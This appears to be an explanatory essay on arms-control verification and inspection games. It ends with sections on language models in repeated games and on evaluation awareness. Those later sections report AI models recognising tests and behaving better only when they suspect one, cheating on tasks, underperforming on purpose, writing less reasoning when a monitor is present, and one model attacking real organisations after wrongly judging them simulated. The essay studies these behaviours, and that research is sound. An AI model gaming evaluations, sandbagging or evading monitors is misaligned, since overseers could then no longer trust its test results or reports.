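The state that is behind may take the greater risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied when states use a technology before they have learned how to limit its dangers. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, it waits until it has caught up. If they are highly hostile and the trailing state is capable enough, it may not wait. A forecast that it will never catch up could then have the same effect as A's forecast of military decline, because the trailing state would have less to gain by waiting.

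## Arms control verification

Rivals in a dangerous race could both be safer if they agreed to limit it, but each would need to know that the other was complying. They can verify this through satellites, spies, inspections and their own reports to each other. In arms control, monitoring can itself be dangerous, because an inspector who visits a base to count missiles may also learn how to destroy it.

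### Enough transparency, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model this problem. State B can arm, and state A can monitor it. Each year A either offers B a share of something they both want or starts a costly conflict, either a war or an arms race. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to invest in new weapons. If B invests, A detects it with probability τ, which is higher if B admits inspectors. There are no false alarms.

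Suppose A and B divide something worth 1 a year and δ is 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. An attempt to arm reduces B's payoff by 0.2 and has a 30% chance of success each year. A conflict now would leave A with 5 and B with 3, while a conflict after B has armed would leave A with 1 and B with 8.

Without a deal, B tries to arm. A would get about 4.2 by tolerating this and 5 by fighting, so it fights, and the conflict destroys 2 of the 10. A deal would avoid that loss but has to meet two conditions.

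The first is the transparency requirement, which is that B must not gain by arming in secret:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds, k is the cost of the attempt, S is the amount the deal saves (2 in this example), W is B's value once it has armed, and V is B's value if A punishes it. The right side is B's expected gain from trying to arm, which is 1.15 in this example. The left side is B's expected loss from trying. A can reward B with up to S for complying, and B loses this reward if the attempt succeeds, since A will then see the new weapons, or if the attempt fails and A detects it. The condition holds if τ is at least 48%.

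If A's own satellites and spies are that good, the deal needs no inspections. Suppose they detect only 20% of attempts. B then has to admit inspectors, whose findings would also help A in a conflict. The second condition, the security requirement, limits how much they can help:

1 + δU − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V₀] ≤ 1/(1 − δ).

U is A's value from a conflict while its inspectors have access, and V₀ is B's value without a deal. The left side is the sum of what A could get by exploiting its access and what B could get by shutting the inspectors out and arming. If this sum is more than the 10 available, no division can satisfy both. In the example, U can be at most 5.72.

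The table assumes that every 10 percentage points of detection added by inspections shift a fixed amount of conflict value from B to A.

| Value shifted to A per 10 points | Detection needed to deter B | Most detection that is safe | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 56% | 92% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 70% | 56% | No |

In the last row, no level of monitoring meets both conditions. The detection needed also rises with each row, because inspections weaken B, which gives it more to gain from new weapons.

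Debs and Monteiro traced arms races and preventive wars to a state's inability to see what its rival was building. Coe and Vaynman answer that the rival could allow inspections, but refuses because the inspecting state cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it sees. They proved that if inspections had no military side effect, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat.

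### Iraq, the interwar navies and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it still kept inspectors out of some sites. Almost all of these were presidential palaces or belonged to the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam Hussein. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States would therefore have put Saddam's life at risk.

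American officials were largely unaware of this fear and took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. The case fits the trade-off but not the model's assumption that each side knows the other's payoffs. Part of the problem was that officials misread the obstruction, since a government might turn inspectors away either because it was hiding weapons or because it was afraid.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them. Armies and air forces were harder to monitor because a country could quickly call up conscripts and convert aircraft factories. Inspections had worked in Germany after the First World War. But Britain would not accept them at home, partly because they would have revealed how little war material it had in stock. France might then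 have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how a change in method can ease the trade-off. In the first round of talks, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, but later realized that it could not accept them at its own sites. In the second round, it proposed access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would detect whether departing missiles were of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could have hidden some violations under this scheme, but both sides judged it good enough.

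Coe and Vaynman point out that these arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, but not how much spending easier verification would have prevented. Government papers are better evidence because they show that officials repeatedly weighed what inspectors would learn.

*Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman 2021) adds that how severe the trade-off is depends partly on leaders' beliefs. Early Soviet leaders also feared that openness would make their citizens doubt the system, but their successors in the mid-1980s worried less about keeping secrets.

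Governments also don't always punish cheating as they do in the model. The Soviet Union broke the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk. The United States stayed in that treaty and signed the INF Treaty before the Soviet Union addressed the violation in 1989. Egel and Vaynman argue that a treaty can be worth keeping after a violation because it still provides information that would otherwise be hard to get.

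Another objection is that domestic politics matters more than espionage. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) summarizes Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification as arguing that technical evidence limits the range of plausible risks, but politicians decide how much risk is acceptable. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents are hard to satisfy only because the inspections that would reassure them are usually too dangerous to accept. The two explanations are hard to separate because a treaty's opponents can cite the danger of spying whether or not it is their real reason for opposing it.

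### Missile silos and biological weapons

How much inspection an agreement needs depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) classifies weapons by two properties. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which depends on how the technology looks in each use, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. The second is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspecting a widely used technology reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

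| | Military use easy to recognize | Military use hard to recognize |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of verification | Nuclear and chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none | Cyber weapons and recent drones: no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe examined 29 cases covering 24 technologies, some of them in more than one period. By their own grading, 23 cases strongly support the theory. Most of the rest are neutral, such as those in which victors imposed limits on a defeated country.

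A missile silo is a large, fixed structure, usually at an isolated military site, and looks nothing like a civilian launch pad. A country can count another's silos from satellite images without sending anyone inside. Biological weapons are much harder to monitor. As Daley notes, the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological agent, and the plant around it may contain valuable trade secrets. An inspector has to go inside and may still be unsure what the fermenter is used for.

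The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no standing verification system. According to Kerr, in *Arms Control in Today's (Dis)Information Environment*, the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly continued a massive programme disguised as civilian medical research. When accidents at its facilities caused deadly outbreaks, it invented other explanations. The convention lacks inspections partly because of the nature of the technology, but also because talks on adding them failed over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls.

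Limits on missiles became easier to verify during the 1960s and early 1970s. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze, but by 1972 they could limit long-range missiles without inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe think changes to the missiles mattered more, because they made military missiles easier to distinguish from space rockets. American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities by 1962, but military and space rockets used the same boosters and pads. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union began to put its military missiles in silos, and by 1971 American analysts could easily tell the two apart.

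Both changes probably helped, but the second shows a limit of better prediction. If cheating and honest behaviour produce the same signals, no model can tell them apart, however many images it analyses. A model helps only when the signals differ in a way that human analysts have missed.

### Better monitoring and better spying

Where such a difference exists, new technology can still make agreements harder to reach. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, proposes judging a technology by how it affects what a state can see without the other side's help, whether the inspected side can control what information inspectors get, and how easily a violator can hide. She applies this test to small satellites, drones, AI and 3D printing.

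Small satellites let a state see more from outside another state's borders. Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program* describes images of Chinese missile silos taken by Planet, a company with more than 200 satellites. The sensor used to verify the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty gave the inspected side control over what inspectors could learn, because it was designed to check only one thing.

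AI can make an arms control deal easier or harder to reach. In the example above, suppose a better model lets A detect 50% of B's attempts from satellite images alone, instead of 20%. A and B can then make a deal without inspections. But if the model instead lets A extract twice as much military information from each visit, that could move them from the second row of the table to the third, where no deal is possible.

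Daley describes a possible feedback loop. The inspected state has to consider what its rival might later infer from the same data with better software, so it hands over less. The rival becomes less certain that the state is complying and asks for more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying. Daley reasons from past arms control about future agreements on AI, so the argument shows a possible danger rather than a measured effect.

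### Detecting a violation in time

Detecting every violation is not enough if the discovery comes too late. Paul Nitze, a former American deputy defence secretary whom *AI Verification* (2021) quotes, said that a state must detect any militarily significant violation early enough to deny the other side its benefit. In other words,

detection lag + time to respond ≤ breakout time.

In its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets a two-part goal for inspectors at each nuclear facility. The quantity part is to establish that nobody has diverted a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The timeliness part is to establish through periodic checks that nobody has taken that much at once.

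How often inspectors need to check depends on the conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if everything else were ready. The table uses figures from *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) to compare the agency's estimates of conversion time with the detection goals it used in 2005.

| Material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
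|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unused compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran objects that a state with the metal could finish the weapon parts weeks before inspectors were expected to notice. Even detection within ten days would leave too little time for the agency to report to its board, let alone for diplomacy to work.

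The quantity goal is also hard to meet. A plant that reprocesses 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year handles about 800 kg of plutonium, and its accounts are typically out by 0.5–1%, or 4–8 kg. A state could therefore take up to enough plutonium for one bomb each year without exceeding the normal margin of error. At a plant ten times the size, it could take that much in about a month. A better prediction of how much plutonium there should be would make such a theft easier to detect.

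Negotiators can also lengthen the breakout time. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited its centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium so that it would need at least a year to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb. If inspectors detected a violation within a month, other governments would have eleven months to respond, compared with one month if the breakout time were two months.

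The 2015 Iran nuclear deal required close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman think that monitoring the bases would have revealed valuable targets to the United States. The deal concentrated on uranium, so the tightest checks were where they posed the least danger to Iran.

A one-year breakout time offers less protection against a secret plant, because some or all of that time could pass before anyone else found the plant. A centrifuge plant that could make 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year would fit into about 500 square metres and might use less than 100 kilowatts of power.

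### Why inspections must be unpredictable

Inspectors can't watch everything all the time. Suppose that a state gains 1 each time it cheats unseen and loses 10 each time inspectors see it. If they watch a random 20% of occasions, cheating has an expected value of

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2.

Watching one occasion in eleven, or about 9%, would be just enough to deter the state.

Now suppose that the state can tell watched from unwatched occasions with 90% accuracy, and cheats only when it seems to be unwatched. On 72% of all occasions it is unwatched and knows it. On another 2% it is watched but thinks it is not. Each time it cheats, the expected value is therefore

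(0.72 × 1 − 0.02 × 10)/0.74 ≈ +0.7.

The inspectors' visits no longer deter cheating, even though the inspectors are no less observant than before. They have to inspect far more often to restore deterrence.

| Accuracy of the state's forecast | Occasions inspectors must watch |
|---|---|
| 50% (worthless) | 9% |
| 75% | 23% |
| 90% | 47% |
| 99% | 91% |

Game theorists call the contest between inspectors and the state they monitor an inspection game. Suppose that each inspection lowers the inspectors' payoff by 1 and each undetected violation lowers it by 20. Both sides randomize in equilibrium, as when Alice decided whether to test her AI investment assistant. The inspectors check one occasion in eleven, which makes the state indifferent between cheating and complying. The state cheats one time in twenty, so skipping an inspection carries an expected loss of 1, the same as inspecting.

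A larger penalty would reduce inspections in this equilibrium but not cheating, which depends only on the inspecting side's payoffs. The inspecting side would do better to commit publicly to inspecting slightly more than one occasion in eleven, since the state would then always comply. It can announce this rate but must keep the dates secret.

Inspectors of uranium enrichment plants have made surprise visits to the centrifuge halls. According to the nuclear physicist Marvin Miller, quoted by Cochran, the procedures had to deter secret production between scheduled inspections without revealing how the centrifuges worked. Since 1995 inspectors have also collected dust from surfaces there, which can show that a plant has made highly enriched uranium. Because the particles remain after production stops, a state gains less from knowing when the inspectors will come.

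India hid preparations for its 1998 nuclear tests from American intelligence partly by working when no satellites were overhead. The satellites' regular orbits made their passes easier to predict.

### Four agreements that failed or ended

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some sites. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

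Suppose 50 tremors a year were suspicious and inspectors chose among them at random. Three visits would give them a 6% chance of reaching the site of a secret test, and seven would give them a 14% chance. If the loss from being caught is ten times the gain from a test, deterrence requires about a 9% chance of detection, so seven visits are enough but three are not. If the loss is twenty times the gain, a 5% chance is enough, and so are three visits. Better analysis could also have made three visits enough in the first case. If it had cut the number of suspicious tremors to 20, three visits would have given a 15% chance.

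Daley writes that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgment of how much doubt a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive verification. Poor detection created the dispute, but fear of spying and different views of acceptable risk kept the two sides from settling it.

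Detection played little part in the end of the naval treaties. The Washington treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three-fifths of the battleship tonnage of Britain or the United States. Japan later demanded equality. It gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and it walked out of a naval conference in London in January 1936. The limits lapsed at the end of that year. Coe and Vaynman attribute the collapse to political changes in Japan and Germany. Better monitoring would not have made Japan want to stay, and the other powers already had time to respond, since they had two years' warning and battleships took years to build.

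Other governments knew what was happening when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and developed nuclear weapons, but they did not find a response that stopped it. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their measurements. A decade of negotiations and partial agreements followed. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Coe and Vaynman's security requirement has to prevent this kind of open defection, in which a state first shuts out the inspectors and then arms. The treaty requires only three months' notice for withdrawal, and the IAEA estimates that a prepared state could turn spent fuel into bomb parts in one to three months. Egel and Vaynman point out that other countries did not rush to acquire nuclear weapons afterwards.

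New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Both countries had known that date since 2021, when they agreed to the only extension the treaty allowed. In 2023, while the treaty was still in force, Russia suspended its participation in inspections and data exchanges but said it would keep to the limits.

Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits after it expired, although backward induction would suggest that the approaching end destroyed the incentive to cooperate. *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such treaties, reports that Donald Trump turned the offer down. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called for a new kind of arms control that includes China. The obstacle was therefore disagreement about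 what should replace the treaty and which countries to include, more than difficulty detecting violations or the end date itself.

Two days after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reported that the Kremlin's spokesman said in late September that negotiations should already have started because they would take a long time. On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association, no negotiations on limits had begun by December.

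New START's expiry also removed what *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* (Rakotoarimanga, 2026) calls the last binding transparency framework for these forces. Each side can still use satellites to count the other's silos and submarines, but they can't show how many warheads a missile carries, which the treaty's inspectors used to check on site.

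## AI agents in repeated games and under observation

Researchers can put the same language model through the same game many times and change one thing, such as the chance that the game will end or the information the model gets about who is watching. Nobody can rerun a treaty with better satellites or a later expiry date to see whether it would have lasted, but these experiments do something similar with AI agents.

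### The prisoner's dilemma

The earliest results come from models that are now several generations old. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. One program defected in the first round of a prisoner's dilemma and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. This resembles grim trigger, but a purely selfish player would also have defected, because the number of rounds was known.

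GPT-4 played differently depending on what the researchers told it about the other player, a program. When they told it exactly what the program would do, it defected in all ten rounds, which earned the most points because its moves couldn't change the program's. When they told it instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it went back to cooperating in round 3. Human subjects in the experiments with noisy signals were also more lenient.

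Akata and colleagues tested forecasting in a different game, in which two players gain by choosing the same option but each prefers a different one. People often take turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, even against a partner that alternated. When asked to forecast that partner's moves, it was right from round 5 on but did not act on its forecasts. When it had to state a forecast before each of its own moves, it began taking turns in round 6. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the 2025 version of the study covered six families of models, and human partners were more likely to think they were playing with a person when the model forecast first.

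Forecasting helped there because both players wanted to match. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defection pays more whatever the forecast.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) tested the effect of the horizon, using payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The three tournaments compared here each began with two copies of each of 12 players, most of them classic strategies such as tit for tat. In each of five phases, everyone played everyone else, and players with above-average scores gained copies in the next phase. The prompt gave the chance that the game would end after each round, which sets δ. The table shows how often the two newer language models cooperated.

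| Chance of ending after each round | δ | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 2% | 96% |

Steady cooperation can be an equilibrium in the first two rows but not in the third. Gemini's behaviour fits the theory. GPT-4o mini cooperated most where the theory gives the least reason to cooperate, and it had died out by the third phase. In a sample of the models' written explanations for their moves in that tournament, 146 of Gemini's 148 mentioned the horizon, as did 3 of GPT-4o mini's 10. One of GPT-4o mini's explanations noted the 75% chance that the game would end, then recommended cooperation to build trust in case it continued.

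Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of partners changed as some players multiplied, so the horizon does not account for the whole difference between rows. Gemini also made mistakes that lost it many points when the future mattered most. At a δ of 0.9, it cooperated only 70% of the time against grim trigger, which never cooperates again after a defection, and averaged 22 points a match, compared with 38 against a more forgiving program.

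AI agents from different companies differ in how forgiving they are. In a tournament where each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round, models from three companies all cooperated more than 90% of the time. But after a partner exploited them, Claude 3 Haiku cooperated in the next round 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%.

### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

Knowing when the game would end had a larger effect in crisis simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides forecast the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which Payne scored at 1,000. The first use of tactical nuclear weapons scored 450, and a threat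 of strategic nuclear strikes scored 850. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not their scores.

Twelve games had a deadline, and nine had only a limit of 40 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2's median peak was 175, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, its median peak was 900, and it won six of eight. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both conditions, but it won all six of its games without a deadline and only two of six with one.

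The models' forecasts failed when they mattered most. Claude's forecasts were off by only 85 points on average, but in one game, when it was close to victory on turn 11 of 12, it read GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 had held back for 18 turns, and on the final turn Gemini cited that record and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accidents turned into all-out war. Axelrod and Iliev's warning about attackers who save their best tools also applies here, because behavior at low stakes poorly predicted what happened when the stakes were high.

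The theory predicts some late escalation, because a side that is losing as the deadline arrives has no future to protect. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios and could not fully separate their effect from the rest of the story. The study also had few games, and no model ever chose any of the eight concessions on offer, however badly it was doing. A model that treats the crisis as a game also faces no real harm from nuclear war. All three models now have successors, so the escalation rates describe the models of early 2026 at best.

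### What differs from human players

Copies of one model can predict each other far better than two people can. If two copies receive the same prompt and choose without randomness, they make the same choice, so each gets 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If randomness lowers the probability that they match to p, and p is the same for either choice, cooperating has the higher expected payoff when p is above 5/7. The same threshold applies to a partner who acts on a prediction. A causal decision theorist would still defect, because one copy's choice does not cause the other's.

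The copies also need information that identifies their partner. By the last phase of Payne and Alloui-Cros's shortest-horizon tournament, Gemini held 16 of the 24 places, so 120 of the 276 matches were between copies of Gemini. These copies almost always defected and got 1 point each. The prompt described the game and the partner's past moves but did not identify the partner.

AI agents can also react within seconds, so the continuous games that Friedman and Oprea studied are relevant to them. If an agent needs five seconds to notice and answer a defection during an hour-long task, its reaction time τ is about 0.0014 of the task's length. By never defecting first, it then gives up at most 0.14% of the payoff from steady cooperation, so knowing when the task will end should do little harm. The signals must be clear, though, because two agents that retaliate within seconds could turn one false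 alarm into a breakdown before any person could step in.

Complete records raise the probability q that a partner notices a defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, raising q from 50% to 95% lowers the δ needed for deterrence from 0.67 to 0.51. But Heller and Mohlin's model of strangers showed that more history does not always help cooperation.

### Recognising a test

A developer and its model also interact repeatedly. The developer sets limits, uses tests and logs to check whether the model follows them, and can retrain or withdraw the model if it doesn't. A model that can tell tests from real work has, in effect, the kind of forecast that let a state gain from cheating in the inspection example.

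AI models now very commonly voice suspicion during tests that they are being evaluated, though voicing a suspicion is different from acting on it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that examines leading models before their release. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

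A model's suspicion that it is being tested would have no predictive value if it arose equally often in ordinary use, so its frequency there matters as much as its frequency in tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, looked for reasoning about graders or oversight in a sample of ChatGPT traffic and confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns. This figure and the rate in tests come from different models and measures, but the gap between them is so wide that suspicion probably helps to distinguish tests from real use.

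Anthropic also looks inside its models for signs that they suspect they are being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers linked this internal suspicion to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little indication of whether the suspicion made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

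*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) compared how often Anthropic's models cheated on a task when the prompt did and did not begin with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, the main comparison used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

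In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose improved its results if the stated purpose was correct and worsened them if it was not. The models seem to have responded more to what they thought the test rewarded than to being observed. That could also explain peralice's result, because the added sentence described what the benchmark measured.

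A model may also behave worse because it thinks nothing in a test is real. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network while leaving its internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

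### Why good test results become weaker evidence

Suppose a developer thinks a new model is equally likely to be steady or conditional. A steady model never breaks the rules, while a conditional one breaks them only when it believes nobody is checking, and then in 10% of cases. The model passes all 50 of the developer's tests.

If the model cannot recognise tests, a conditional model would pass all 50 with a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The developer can then be more than 99% sure that the model is steady. If a conditional model recognises 95% of tests, it breaks the rules in only 0.5% of them and passes all 50 with a probability of 78%. The probability that the model is conditional falls only from 50% to

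0.78/(1 + 0.78) ≈ 44%.

The developer would need about 1,050 clean tests to be as confident as 50 would make it with a model that cannot recognise them.

When a model suspects it is being tested, a failure is still stronger evidence than a pass. A model that misbehaves despite its suspicion has shown what it is willing to do, and the suspicion may be wrong, as it was in the AISI incident. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

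Developers can also monitor models at work, but this may be getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they expected. One of these properties is written reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that, without writing out any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could only solve problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. OpenAI's agents also wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew a monitor was present.

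### The view that detection is beside the point

All this assumes that the agent would like to defect. If an agent gets nothing it wants from defecting, the temptation T − R is zero or negative, and the incentive constraint holds even when there is no chance of detection. In its written principles for Claude, Anthropic asks it to behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". Some people come close, such as the resilient cooperators in Mao and colleagues' experiment.

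Training can change a model's behaviour. Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed OpenAI's o3, now an old model, through its training. Alignment training took place between the end of capabilities training and the model's release. Over that period, misconduct in a test that tempts a model to falsify records fell from 95% of runs to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 55% to 3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or only to stop writing such reasoning down. In another test, where high scores would have blocked the model's release, deliberate underperformance rose from 2% to 11% over the same period.

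Newer models also behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers investigated the AISI incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. When AISI asked Mythos 5.2 to try to leave a restricted environment, it refused in 64% of runs. These refusals are just as hard to interpret, because an agent could refuse either because it respects limits or because it guessed what the examiners wanted to see.

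AISI interviewed 25 experts for its May 2026 report *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* They disagreed about whether a model's behavior in tests designed to tempt it into wrongdoing is meaningful evidence. The report also concludes that existing oversight methods largely work well on today's systems.

### What would tell the two kinds of agent apart

The most direct experiment changes only the stated chance of detection. In a repeated game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a discount factor (δ) of 0.6, a partner must notice at least 67% of defections to deter them. An agent that weighs detection should defect when the stated chance is 50% and cooperate when it is 80%. An agent that would cooperate regardless of detection should cooperate in both cases, and also when the chance is zero.

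An agent that ignores the odds of a game continuing might not understand them. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating when the game was almost certain to end soon, and its written reasons suggest that it reasoned poorly about the horizon at least as much as that it acted on principle. Experimenters would first have to check that the agent can work out which choice has the higher payoff. They would also have to keep the apparent purpose of the test the same, given what Hsu and Arnesen found, and the agent would have to believe what they told it.

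Researchers can change an agent's internal state instead of relying on its trust. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes such an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model. When Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that some of its good conduct depended on suspecting a test. An agent that would cooperate whether or not it suspected a test should behave the same with those features suppressed, as long as suppressing them doesn't damage its other abilities.

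More realistic tests also help. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* uses real conversations, with identifying details removed, to simulate a new model's release. A model should find these simulations harder to distinguish from real use than invented scenarios that tempt it to misbehave. The final check is still how the agent behaves in real use, preferably comparing tasks it believes are closely monitored with similar tasks it believes are not.

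That comparison is slow when misconduct is rare. To be 95% confident that an agent breaks the rules less than once in 10,000 tasks, a developer needs about 30,000 tasks without a violation and a reliable way to find any violation afterward. Even that record covers only the temptations the agent has faced so far. For example, GPT-5.2's opponents had seen it hold back for many turns, all of them before the deadline.

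## International agreements on AI

A developer can test its own model and read its logs, but a government that wants another government to limit its AI development has far less information. It will probably also have to give the other government any access it demands for itself.

### What exists in December 2026

No binding treaty limits the training of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Governments have so far agreed on principles and on talks.

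At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reported this agreement but no major breakthroughs. A regular dialogue was due to start by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In November, the two presidents met again, in Shenzhen, and agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Neither side had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

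On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to accept that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham wants the G20 to adopt a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs the group in 2027. The compact would provide for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center of 2027* (2026). These measures would govern how companies run and check their systems but would not limit the size of the models they train. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law.

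The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses commitments that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made in September as part of a proposed slowdown.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence, has drafted a much stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) would have the United States and China monitor or ban training runs above set sizes. It would also restrict some research, because better algorithms and hardware make it possible to train a dangerous model with a smaller run.

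### A rule for large training runs

Daley examines a more modest rule. The United States and China would each have to declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation, and let the other monitor it. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat would compare those records with chip inventories and could ask for access if they didn't match.

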